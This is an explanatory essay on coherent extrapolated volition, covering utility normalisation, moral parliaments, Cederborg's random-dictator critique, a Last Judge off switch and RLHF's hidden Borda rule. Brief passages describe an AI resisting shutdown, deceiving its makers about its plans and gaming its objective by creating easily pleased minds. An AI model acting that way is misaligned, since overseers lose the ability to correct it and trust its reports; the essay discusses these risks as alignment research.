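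Adding up utilities can prevent a majority from harming a minority if the scales are sensible. If 51 of 100 people each gain 1 and the other 49 each lose 10, the total is 51 − 490 = −439, so the AI would leave the minority alone.

Cederborg's other example shows how equal variance can give one person enormous power. Suppose there are N possible futures, and a man scores one of them at 1 and all the others at 0. The variance of his scores is about 1/N, so the standard deviation, its square root, is about 1/√N. To give him the same spread as everyone else, the rule divides his scores by this number, which multiplies them by about √N. The gap between his scores for his preferred future and any other is then about 10 with 100 futures, and 1,000 with a million.

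A woman who scores half the futures at 1 and the other half at 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so her scaled stake is 2 however many futures there are. If eight billion people like her would all lose if the man got his choice, their combined stake is 16 billion. The man outweighs them once √N passes 16 billion, at an N of about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

That is fewer possibilities than it sounds, because 68 independent yes-or-no details are enough to distinguish about 3 × 10²⁰ futures. If everyone else finds the man's choice so horrible that they dislike it a thousand times as much, the threshold rises a millionfold, but 88 such details are still enough to reach it.

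Weighting futures by probability doesn't remove the problem either, because someone who cares only about a very unlikely future still gets a huge stake. The zero–one rule would prevent this by setting everyone's stake at 1, but its results can depend on irrelevant options. Equalizing variance therefore gives people an equal say only in a statistical sense, and it favors those who are indifferent between almost all futures.

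In philosophy, a utility monster is someone whose utilities swamp everybody else's. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, one reader warned that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters, just as they do to stuff ballot boxes. Another imagined brainwashing a group of people and then turning them into utility monsters. An AI could reduce this danger by extrapolating people only as they were before it existed, but that wouldn't help against someone who already cared about a single future.

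Yudkowsky joined the discussion and agreed that the choice of scale was the big issue. To test intuitions, he imagined an auction in which everybody has the same amount of money and can pay either to bring about an option or to prevent it. Cederborg's man could spend everything on his one future, but eight billion people with as much money each could pay to block it. Yudkowsky didn't work this out as a complete scheme. Bargaining between delegates is another way to limit what a single person can win.

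### When people expect different things

The discussion so far has assumed that people disagree only about what they want. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) considered what happens when they also disagree about the facts. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one person, judged by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for another, judged by theirs.

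In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

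A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this deal. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one-third, Bob gets it all, and in between the robot splits it. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal robot must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes nine times Bob's. When people share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

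A bet over one cake is harmless, but the shifts in weight compound. If Alice and Bob disagreed in the same way about ten separate cakes and Alice was right every time, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times his. Bob would have agreed to this in advance, because he expected to win. But he could end up with almost no influence over a powerful AI only because he predicted badly, and his children, who made no bet, could suffer as well.

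Critch and Russell wanted to make shared AI systems attractive enough that rival countries would build one together instead of racing to build their own. They noted that the partners would have to remain willing to honour the agreement after the bets were settled, when the loser has most reason to leave. Their proof also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

CEV should largely avoid this problem, because the "knew more" clause replaces everyone's beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones. People who shared those beliefs would have no factual disagreements to bet on. But the governments or companies that had to agree to build the system would still negotiate based on their current beliefs.

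## How coherent extrapolated volition settles disagreement

Correcting people's beliefs settles some disagreements without any rule for combining preferences. In an example from Arbital, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other thinks it is a million times smaller. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be happy with a compromise. But they could agree to build an AI that works out the figure from the evidence.

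People who argue about bullfighting may disagree because one of them is wrong about how much bulls suffer, or they may know the same facts and still want different things. "Coherent" in CEV refers to how Yudkowsky handles the disagreements that remain after extrapolation.

### Acting only where wishes agree

Nearly everyone, however well informed, would not want to be turned into paperclips by a runaway AI. Extrapolated people would probably still like different pizza toppings. According to Arbital, an AI that follows CEV should therefore prevent the paperclip outcome but not interfere with people's choice of toppings. It shouldn't average their tastes or give everyone the most popular topping.

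Nobody loses anything if the AI leaves pizza alone, because people can each choose their own. Bullfights are harder, because if the AI leaves them alone they will continue, which Ben wants and Clara doesn't.

Arbital gives the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should bring a juice they both like, as long as it isn't poisonous. If there is no such juice, you could bring one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, or the reverse, perhaps tossing a coin to decide who gets the juice they like.

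According to Arbital, finding no agreement at all, even about the paperclips, would suggest a mistake in the extrapolation method, since there must be some way to help a large group of people, even if only by giving pizza to the hungry ones. This argument is convincing for emergencies, but it gives little guidance on dividing up galaxies, where people's ideals are more likely to conflict.

### The rules of 2004

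Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes. The wishes must be clear and predictable, and no strong disagreement can counter them. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish. It falls as more people object, though confused objections reduce it less.

Yudkowsky thought a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%, so coherent extrapolated volition isn't a majority vote. For example, if each person in the larger group cared with a strength of 1 and each person in the smaller group with a strength of 10, the totals per 100 people would be 60 and 100. Yudkowsky gave no such scale, and using one would require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which makes adding up utilities so difficult.

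His rule that blocking a future takes less agreement than steering towards one also depended on how specific the plan was. A fairly small group might be able to stop anyone from dismantling the Moon, because a ban rules out only one narrow possibility. Moving all of humanity into floating cities would need near-unanimity, because it rules out nearly every other way of living.

It isn't always obvious whether an AI is blocking an outcome or steering humanity towards one. An AI that abolished ageing would prevent billions of deaths, but it would also steer humanity into a very specific kind of future. The rule therefore depends on what the programmers treat as the normal course of events.

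As with one person's wishes, the AI was to shut down safely if humanity's were too chaotic to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky soon moved the rules about coherence and influence, among others, out of the starting procedure because they could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. Suppose 70% of people's extrapolated wishes favour a much better procedure, but the rules require 90% for such a specific change. The AI would have to keep the old procedure, and the 70% couldn't lower the threshold. He wanted people to compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, so he thought a large enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

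Yudkowsky kept the instruction to stop safely and relied on it again later in the essay. But he gave up the rules that made it easy for a minority to block decisions. He didn't say by how much one side had to win, which left CEV without a definite way to settle disagreements.

### A parliament of moral theories

Arbital later suggested a parliament, an idea from work on a different problem. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked what someone should do if she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Suppose that having a child who is happy, but less happy than most people, would add 5 units to the world's total happiness but lower the average by 2. If she is unsure whether the total or the average matters, she can't simply subtract one number from the other.

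Bostrom had been working on the problem with Toby Ord, and their best suggestion was to imagine a parliament inside her head:

1. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true.
2. The delegates bargain, and can trade support on one issue for support on another.
3. As they bargain, they believe that a lottery will decide the result, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
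4. They vote, and the option with the most votes wins. The lottery never takes place.

Because the delegates expect a lottery, large groups have a reason to bargain even with small ones. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a group with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. No lottery actually happens, so there is no risk of drawing an option that hardly anyone supports.

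In Bostrom's example, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that she should look after only herself (egoism) and a 10% chance that she should maximise total happiness. She ends up living selfishly, except that she donates some of her income to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right.

Newberry and Ord (2021) made the idea more precise in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to the view that eating pork is always wrong.

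If she follows her most probable theory, she will eat the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will eat the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But in a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. All the delegates want to keep the dish they most dislike out of the lottery, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry.

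If the parliament decides questions one at a time, its choices can form a cycle, like the votes of Dana, Emil and Femi. A single vote on all the questions together avoids this. Newberry and Ord considered such a vote far too complicated to guide a person, but it might be manageable for a superintelligence.

### A parliament of people

In the version of CEV that Arbital describes, the delegates represent people instead of moral theories. Each delegate knows what one person would want after extrapolation, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

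People can then use their influence on whatever they care about most. Clara could use nearly all of hers to protect animals, while Ben might give up his bullfights in exchange for a slightly bigger city. According to Arbital, few people in a very rich future would probably gain much from hurting animals, so a small but determined minority should be able to prevent it. This restores much of the 2004 rule about strong preferences, but the AI doesn't have to measure whether Clara cares more than Ben.

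Dale and Saad also make a case for a parliamentary approach, but for a different reason. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, they examine what it means for AI if evolution explains our moral beliefs in a way that gives us reason to doubt them.

### The flaw in the random-dictator baseline

What people will accept in a negotiation depends on what they would get if it failed. This is a central concern of bargaining theory, which *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies to the problem Bostrom raised. Delegates in the parliament who can't reach a deal expect the lottery. If they all vote for their own ideal futures, it is as though a randomly chosen person will become dictator of the world.

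Newberry and Ord thought "random dictator" was a misleading name for their system, because the winning vote may be for a compromise. But the prospect of a dictator pushes the delegates to compromise.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this gives terrible power to anyone who wants other people to suffer. He imagined a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment.

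Suppose that 1% of people want to ruin everyone else's future. An ordinary person scores a good future at +1, ruin at −100, and a future no better than nothing at 0. If the other 99% vote for the good future, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to her. She would do better with a guaranteed 0. Her delegate will therefore give up almost everything that made the future good if the 1% agree not to vote for ruin.

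The worse she considers ruin, the more her delegate will concede. If she scores ruin at −10,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so her delegate would accept a guaranteed future worth −99, which is nearly as bad as the ruin in the first example. It also takes fewer spoilers to make the lottery worse than nothing. If ruin is a million times as bad as a good future is good, about one person in a million is enough, or 8,000 people out of eight billion.

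Cederborg thought that a superintelligence could easily invent a punishment bad enough for this. His example of the "lesser" punishment that the heretics might accept was an AI that creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments the minds for 10¹⁵ years. A reader who reviewed the post pointed out that the problem could also arise without such enormous numbers, among five people with some cake, if one of them is a sadist.

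The lottery isn't real, and in an actual vote the 1% would lose. The other 99% give up their future to avoid a danger that exists only because the designers told their delegates to believe in it. A ban on threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics really would prefer the punishment.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that the argument was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

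The same lottery seems fairly harmless in Kira's case. Newberry and Ord argued that a theory can't gain power in the parliament by treating every decision as high-stakes, since it still has the same number of delegates. Also, none of Kira's theories recommends a dinner because another theory condemns it. But among billions of people, one person's ideal future may be designed to be somebody else's worst.

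Extrapolation might remove some of these wishes. Someone who wants heretics to burn because he thinks God commands it might change his mind if he learned that there was no such command. Others might simply hate their enemies, and still hate them after learning everything. Nobody knows how many such people there would be, but the arithmetic shows that even a very small number could be too many.

### Ignoring hostile wishes

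To fix this, Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore some preferences about other people. It would count a preference about Steve only if the preference showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish him fails both tests. If the worst a spoiler could now do were to leave everyone else with nothing, an outcome those people score at 0, the lottery would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to an ordinary person. The spoilers would then have very little to bargain with.

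Deciding which preferences are about Steve is harder. A man who wants the entire Earth as his private deer park has a wish about land, but Steve would have to leave or die for him to get it. Concern for someone's well-being can also be unwelcome. Alicorn might not want an AI to count other people's sincere belief that she would be better off whittling her own flute. And a murderer wouldn't approve of the wish to lock him up, so the AI would have to treat that wish as concern for his victims.

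The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. A sadist who wanted to create new minds and torment them might have no preferences about Steve. If Steve cared about those minds, his delegate would again have to give things up to prevent something horrible. Cederborg claimed only that any common-sense version of the rule would stop the fanatics in his example. He considered this kind of protection necessary but not sufficient.

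### Leaving nobody worse off

Another repair would let the AI consider only changes that leave nobody worse off than they would have been without a superintelligence. The lottery would then choose among those changes. This would rule out tormenting heretics, because that makes them worse off.

However, spiteful people would gain a veto, and their spite could win them a larger share. For example, nine ordinary people and one spiteful man might share a machine that can make 20 cakes. The ordinary people care only about how many cakes they get. The spiteful man's score is the number of cakes he gets minus the number that everyone else gets. If they each get two, he scores 2 − 18 = −16 and blocks the plan. If he gets 11 and the others get one each, he scores 11 − 9 = 2, and everybody is better off than with no cakes.

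This is unfair, but it is much better than torment. The repair fails if no compensation would satisfy the man. Suppose he thinks that a world run by an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than a world with no such AI, however much cake he gets. The AI can't punish the heretics without making them worse off, and it can't leave them unpunished without making him worse off by his own standards, so it can't do anything. Even in a population of eight billion, one person like him and one heretic who objects to being punished are enough to cause this.

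The designers could ignore his opinion of how other people are treated and consider only how his own life goes. That would remove his veto, but they would again have to decide which preferences are really about other people.

An AI that does nothing is a much safer failure than one that torments people. But humanity would lose the help the AI could have given, and somebody else might build a worse one.

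### Changing the baseline

The designers could also remove the imaginary lottery. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, 1% of people couldn't extract anything from the other 99%. But as Cederborg pointed out, a united majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which is what the lottery was meant to prevent.

A different baseline, such as the AI doing nothing if the talks fail, might keep the incentive to bargain. An ordinary person would then have no reason to make concessions to the spoilers, because they couldn't ruin her future without a deal. But if a deal needs everyone's agreement, people who are already comfortable can demand more than those who desperately need help.

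Alternatively, everyone could get an equal share of the available resources if the talks fail. The spoilers would then control 1% of the resources instead of having a 1% chance of controlling everything. This would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to decide what people may do with their shares, as the objections to Roko's separate utopias showed. Yudkowsky didn't say in his note which baseline he would use instead.

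### Whether an AI that serves a group endangers its members

Cederborg extended the argument from his example to any "Group AI", his term for an AI that does what a group wants, however its designers define that. The term includes every version of CEV and an AI that follows majority votes. In all of these designs, Steve is one person among billions, so he has no meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg concluded that launching such an AI would probably be very bad for Steve, even if it worked as intended.

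Cederborg is right that Steve would have almost no influence, but it doesn't follow that the result would probably be bad. A citizen of a large country has almost no influence over whether the law allows people to torture her, but she may still be safe because nearly everyone else wants torture to be illegal. Some group procedures also protect minorities better than others. The 2004 rules would have let a determined 10% block many things, and adding up utilities on sensible scales can stop a majority from doing great harm for a small gain. His example shows that one plausible design could be disastrous, but not that most would be.

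The claim is also partly true by definition, because Cederborg says that an AI with his rule about well-being and consent would no longer count as a Group AI. His practical advice is more useful than the claim. He thinks designers should build protection for individuals into the procedure instead of relying on the group's goodwill. That is more important for a superintelligence than for a government, because a superintelligence could do far worse things to people and nobody could escape from it.

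A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg's 2025 post, doubted that these designs were worth analysing. The commenter expected the first very capable AIs to follow instructions, because such AIs are easier to build and their makers would rather pursue their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that the problem would remain. Arbital also recommends starting with a limited AI and attempting CEV only later. The people in charge of an obedient AI might eventually ask it to serve all of humanity, and they would still have to choose how to settle disagreements. He argued that they couldn't leave this choice to the AI, because people also disagree about how to settle disagreements.

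Building in protection conflicts with Yudkowsky's decision in 2004 to leave any bill of rights to humanity's extrapolated wishes. But in the version of parliamentary CEV that Cederborg analysed, the delegates vote only once, on what AI should come next. If the fanatics can extract concessions before that vote, ordinary people's delegates may bargain away the bill of rights before anyone can adopt it. The programmers would therefore have to write at least some protection themselves before the bargaining begins, and risk getting it wrong.

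## Whose wishes count and who may stop the result

The programmers would have to decide whose wishes CEV counts. They can't leave this decision to CEV itself, because the AI needs a starting group before it can work out what anyone wants. Yudkowsky chose all living humans, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. His choice leaves out animals, the dead, people not yet born and any conscious software.

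### The case for starting with living humans

One of Arbital's three reasons for not including other mammals is that people may be wrong about how much mammals matter. If humans would want to include them after learning more, the AI will discover this and can add them later, whereas a mistaken inclusion could be permanent. Another reason is that extrapolated animals might want very strange things. In the article's worst case, they outvote humanity and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

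As the article acknowledges, these two reasons would also let the programmers leave out the rest of humanity. Strangers may have horrifying extrapolated wishes too, and the programmers' better-informed selves could include those strangers later. The argument therefore depends on the third reason, avoiding a fight. Living people can support, tolerate or try to stop the project, but animals can't. If the programmers gave bulls a vote, they would be siding with Clara, who wants to end bullfights, against Ben, who enjoys them. In a parliament of extrapolated people, Clara can use her own influence to protect bulls. She would rather have that protection built in and save her influence for something else, but Ben may not think that is fair.

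People might also settle on "all living humans" without much negotiation. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow only her wishes, and Bob wants it to follow only his. Neither can give Carol a good reason to favor their wishes over the other's, so all three may as well agree to include everyone.

The dead have a better claim to be included than animals do. Some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the work, and their wishes would probably seem less alien to us than animals' wishes. But the dead can't withdraw their support, and the living can vote to include them later.

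Small children and cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope that doctors will one day revive them) can't withdraw their support either. Arbital would include children, and any patients whom doctors could revive, because they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and ignoring them seems unkind. These are decent reasons, but most of them also apply to pet dogs.

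### Giving every sentient being a vote

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, those that can have good or bad experiences. He compares ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but women would be foolish to rely on that. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under CEV, but at greater risk, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already keep huge numbers of animals in factory farms.

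Moret is most worried about suffering on a far larger scale than anything on Earth so far. Humans might spread wildlife to other planets, or run detailed simulations of history that contain conscious minds. Software is easy to copy, and a suffering program might keep running without anyone noticing that it suffers. He expects that if every such mind gained a vote as soon as it existed, the AI would almost certainly stop the suffering.

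If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of minds that wanted something trivial and score well by pleasing them. Under Moret's rule, the AI serves only those who exist at the time, and they decide which new minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will also get a say. This removes the AI's incentive to create easily pleased minds. But a majority could still create newcomers who share its views and use them to outvote everyone else.

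The number of existing animals is a problem too. A commenter on Moret's paper pointed out that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human. Moret replied that a being's weight should be the strength of its interests multiplied by the probability that it is sentient. But even if there were only a 1% chance that ants are sentient, and their interests were a thousandth as strong as a person's, together they would count as much as 200 billion people, or 25 times the human population.

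Moret answered that extrapolated ants might want very different things from real ones, and that the AI would look for outcomes that suited everybody. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that the AI would drive humans extinct. He said the reader's objections had made him less confident that anyone should implement his proposal.

Another reader imagined a vast alien civilisation whose members each mildly dislike the existence of humans. An AI that added up everyone's wishes might kill us to please them. Someone else replied that a large enough group can have a small one killed this way under any version of CEV, including the version that counts only humans' wishes.

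Moret warns in his paper that an AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. He adds that people who preferred ordinary CEV might react so strongly against his version that animals ended up worse off. He claims only that there are strong reasons for including all sentient beings, and he accepts that other reasons could outweigh those.

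His comparison with men shows that leaving animals out is a moral choice the programmers can't avoid making, but not that animals need votes. A rule against cruelty could protect animals without giving them a say in the future, much as the law protects babies who can't vote. But the programmers would have to write that rule themselves, and Yudkowsky refused to write even a bill of rights for humans.

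### Equal votes and unequal power

A commenter on Arbital doubted that giving living people equal weight is an obvious choice. Carol, who is rich, might want weights based on people's present influence. Dennis might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might want to count future generations.

The commenter argued that if the purpose is to prevent a fight, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights give a reason to fight to the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. For example, an investor who controls a millionth of the world's wealth has 8,000 times the average share, but under equal weights she would have one eight-billionth of the influence, the same as everyone else.

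Someone with more power than most may not mind an equal say if the future is so rich that she can have whatever she wants for herself. But if she cares about what happens to distant galaxies, a smaller say is a real loss to her. The reply on the page pointed to the article's new sections on whom to include and on selfish majorities, but conceded that they probably wouldn't satisfy the commenter. Those sections explain why the programmers might include everybody, but not why people with more power would accept equal weights. It may help that equality is simple and many people find it fair, but we wouldn't expect a negotiation between unequal parties to produce it.

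Yudkowsky also considered giving more weight to wise and kind people, but strongly disliked the idea. Programmers who chose the definition of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. And if even the wisest people aren't wise enough, the AI has to extrapolate them further, so it may as well extrapolate everyone.

Yudkowsky tested his reasoning by imagining that unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers were building the AI and asking themselves what they would want an atheist American Jew to do in their place. He wouldn't follow an instruction to implement the Qur'an, so the best they could do is ask him to include the whole world, about a quarter of which is Muslim. Yudkowsky thought he should follow the advice he would give the programmers. This is a good argument for groups that fear each other's AI, but it has less force for a group that is sure it will build the only one.

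### A selfish majority

Including everyone could still lead to terrible results if a large majority turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, as Yudkowsky feared in 2004. He thought most people wished to be better than they were, but called his own reasoning for this worthless. Dale and Saad are more pessimistic about people's existing preferences, and argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with those preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

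In Arbital's version of the problem, 90% of extrapolated people would allow conscious artificial beings to be owned as slaves, as long as they were among the owners. The builders are in the other 10%. Fairness to the majority no longer settles what the builders should do, because they also have to consider fairness to the slaves. Overruling the majority wouldn't betray the builders' supporters, since the majority never supported the project. A parliament wouldn't help, because the majority would gain too much from owning slaves to trade the right away.

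Arbital's answer is a check in three stages:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV but doesn't act on it yet.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This group votes yes or no on everyone's CEV, and the AI acts on it if the answer is yes.
3. If the answer is no, the AI works out a fallback CEV. It starts with all living humans again, but leaves out any extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

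Suppose 90 out of 100 people want slaves. The contributors reject that future, and the AI predicts what each of the 100 would do with absolute power. If 85 of the 90 would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare, the AI excludes those 85. The remaining 15 then choose a future, which will probably not include slavery, since only five of them wanted it.

The contributors can approve or reject the result but can't edit it. They must judge whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would prefer the fallback. Otherwise they might reject a good future to get one they liked slightly better. The AI also ignores any concern the extrapolated majority has about the vote, so that the threat of a veto doesn't change what the majority asks for.

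The fallback is meant to be poetic justice. A person whom the AI leaves out can hardly complain that the builders acted without her consent, because she would have done the same to them. This is a fair reply to a selfish person, but some people want cruel things for unselfish reasons. A fanatic who cares deeply about heretics and believes punishment will save them might pass the test. The contributors could still reject the result, but then the AI would shut down and help nobody. If the contributors were selfish themselves, they might approve of slavery at the second stage.

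### The Last Judge

The contributors' vote depends on extrapolation, so an error in extrapolation could compromise both the result and the vote meant to check it. Yudkowsky also considered having a living person check the result. This "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "stop".

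Arbital explains the difficulty with a story about ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they gave it their own values, it would fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. They wisely choose CEV instead, but when they see the result, they are horrified that nobody dies gloriously any more and are tempted to change the program until the battles come back. If they refuse to look in order to avoid that temptation, they may miss a programming error that turns the world into paperclips.

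Limiting the judge to one answer reduces the programmers' temptation to interfere, because they don't learn what she saw and can't adjust the future to their taste. Arbital suggests, as an extreme example, that she could sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers "stop". Looking at the predicted future may also be dangerous, since it could contain things that manipulate anyone who sees them.

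Yudkowsky's rule for the programmers was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could still get their way by trying one version after another, so he would limit them to about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts was incompetent.

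### Telling a shocking success from a failure

The Last Judge's task is hard because, as Yudkowsky argued in his fun theory posts, even a good future would probably shock us. His 2004 paper gives the example of Americans in 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to such marriages. As Last Judges, they might have stopped a future that most people now consider much better than the world of 1800.

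Suppose that CEV has a 50% chance of working, that 90% of successful futures would shock the judge, and that 95% of failed ones would. If she is shocked, the probability of failure rises only to 0.95 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 51%, so her shock is very weak evidence of failure. These numbers are invented, and some failures would be unmistakable, such as a solar system full of paperclips, which the judge would know to reject.

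But the judge might not see the paperclips. In 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published his *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. It argues that people can't inspect a superhuman AI's plans and tell whether the consequences will be good. A deceptive AI could also choose what to show its makers. A judge is therefore most useful when the AI reports its predictions honestly and something has gone obviously wrong.

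Cederborg considered giving the off switch to an extrapolated person, who might understand more than a living judge. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he describes several ways this could fail. The switch might be faulty, or reckless people might remove it. If it kept stopping the launch, sensible people might also disable it because they thought it was broken and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse.

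Extrapolation could go wrong in a subtler way if the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is. Their extrapolation of Steve might not really be Steve, yet understand everything that has happened, including that it isn't based on a human. It might feel so uncomfortable about interfering with human decisions that it approves the launch, even though the AI will harm Steve. Steve wouldn't object, because he wouldn't have noticed the mistake.

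Cederborg doesn't oppose adding a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes every crash harmless.

### How the procedure can replace itself

CEV is only a starting procedure, so it can rewrite itself, give way to something else or shut down if extrapolated humanity wants that. Yudkowsky saw it as a way to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" and expected it to turn gradually into ordinary voting. An AI needs to extrapolate people's wishes because people often choose things they would later regret. As people became wiser, their actual choices would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until the AI could just count their votes.

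Replacing the first version would let people correct many, but not all, of the programmers' mistakes. The first version has to judge what should replace it, so an error in how it reads people also affects that judgement. In Yudkowsky's joke about a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant, the program would ask the plant whether it wanted a better program. A selfish majority could also abuse the power to rewrite the rules. Yudkowsky expected humanity to add a bill of rights, which might limit such abuse because he thought it could bind every later version, even if people changed their minds.

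### Why CEV should not come first

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote about CEV as the goal of the first superintelligence, but he later changed his mind. Arbital describes CEV as something a project might agree to attempt with its second AI, after building a more limited one that carries out particular tasks.

CEV gives the AI an open-ended mission to pursue without further instructions, so mistakes would be harder to catch. CEV is also very complicated. Even "know more" is hard to define precisely, so the programmers might first need an AI that understands what people mean by their requests, and before that an AI that can learn goals at all. If each of these three layers had an independent 80% chance of working the first time, the chance that all three would work the first time would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

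In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt. He discussed the alternative of a "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. He thought this was also likely to fail, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but less hopeless than CEV.

CEV could still be useful before anyone builds it. People could agree in advance that once a limited AI has removed the immediate danger, the next one will serve everybody. Arbital suggests setting up checks now to hold the future builders to that promise, because whoever controls the first AI might otherwise prefer to keep their power.

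Waiting also may not leave enough time to study the problem. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, argue that a limited AI might not do enough to reduce the pressure to hurry within the project that built it. The people best at getting an AI to pursue a goal wouldn't necessarily be good at judging whether the goal was safe. They could ask AI assistants to help, but building good enough assistants might require first committing, at least partly, to a particular goal.

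## Attempts to collect and combine real people's values for AI

Nobody has built an AI that follows CEV, but companies already train AI systems on the judgements of many people who disagree. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A program learns from thousands of these choices to score any reply, and the company then trains its chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

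RLHF relies on what raters choose on the spot. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the boxes, it would record that Fred asked for box A.

### The voting rule hidden in human ratings

The scoring program treats each reply as having one true score and disagreement between raters as chance. If two replies have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that this kind of formula can fit every individual without fitting the group. The program still produces a single score for each reply, so it combines people's preferences even though nobody chose a rule for combining them.

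Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores learned from people's comparisons rank replies by Borda count, if there is plenty of data and every pair comes up equally often. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Ranking by it gives the same order as a vote in which people award points by rank.

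Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a woman who is thinking of leaving her job. The numbers for how much each group of raters values each reply come from an example in the paper.

| | Blunt reply | Friendly reply | Vague reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

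The blunt reply beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, and its average value is more than twice as high as theirs. But the friendly reply gets more votes in total, 130 to 120, because it beats the vague one by 90 to 10, so RLHF would train the chatbot to be friendly. Without the vague reply, the blunt one would win, which is the dependence on irrelevant alternatives that Arrow's theorem is about.

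The rule also rewards lying. If the 60 raters who love the blunt reply pretended to prefer the vague one to the friendly one, the friendly reply would win only 35% of its comparisons, and their favourite would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it come from richer families, and they give low ratings to replies about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

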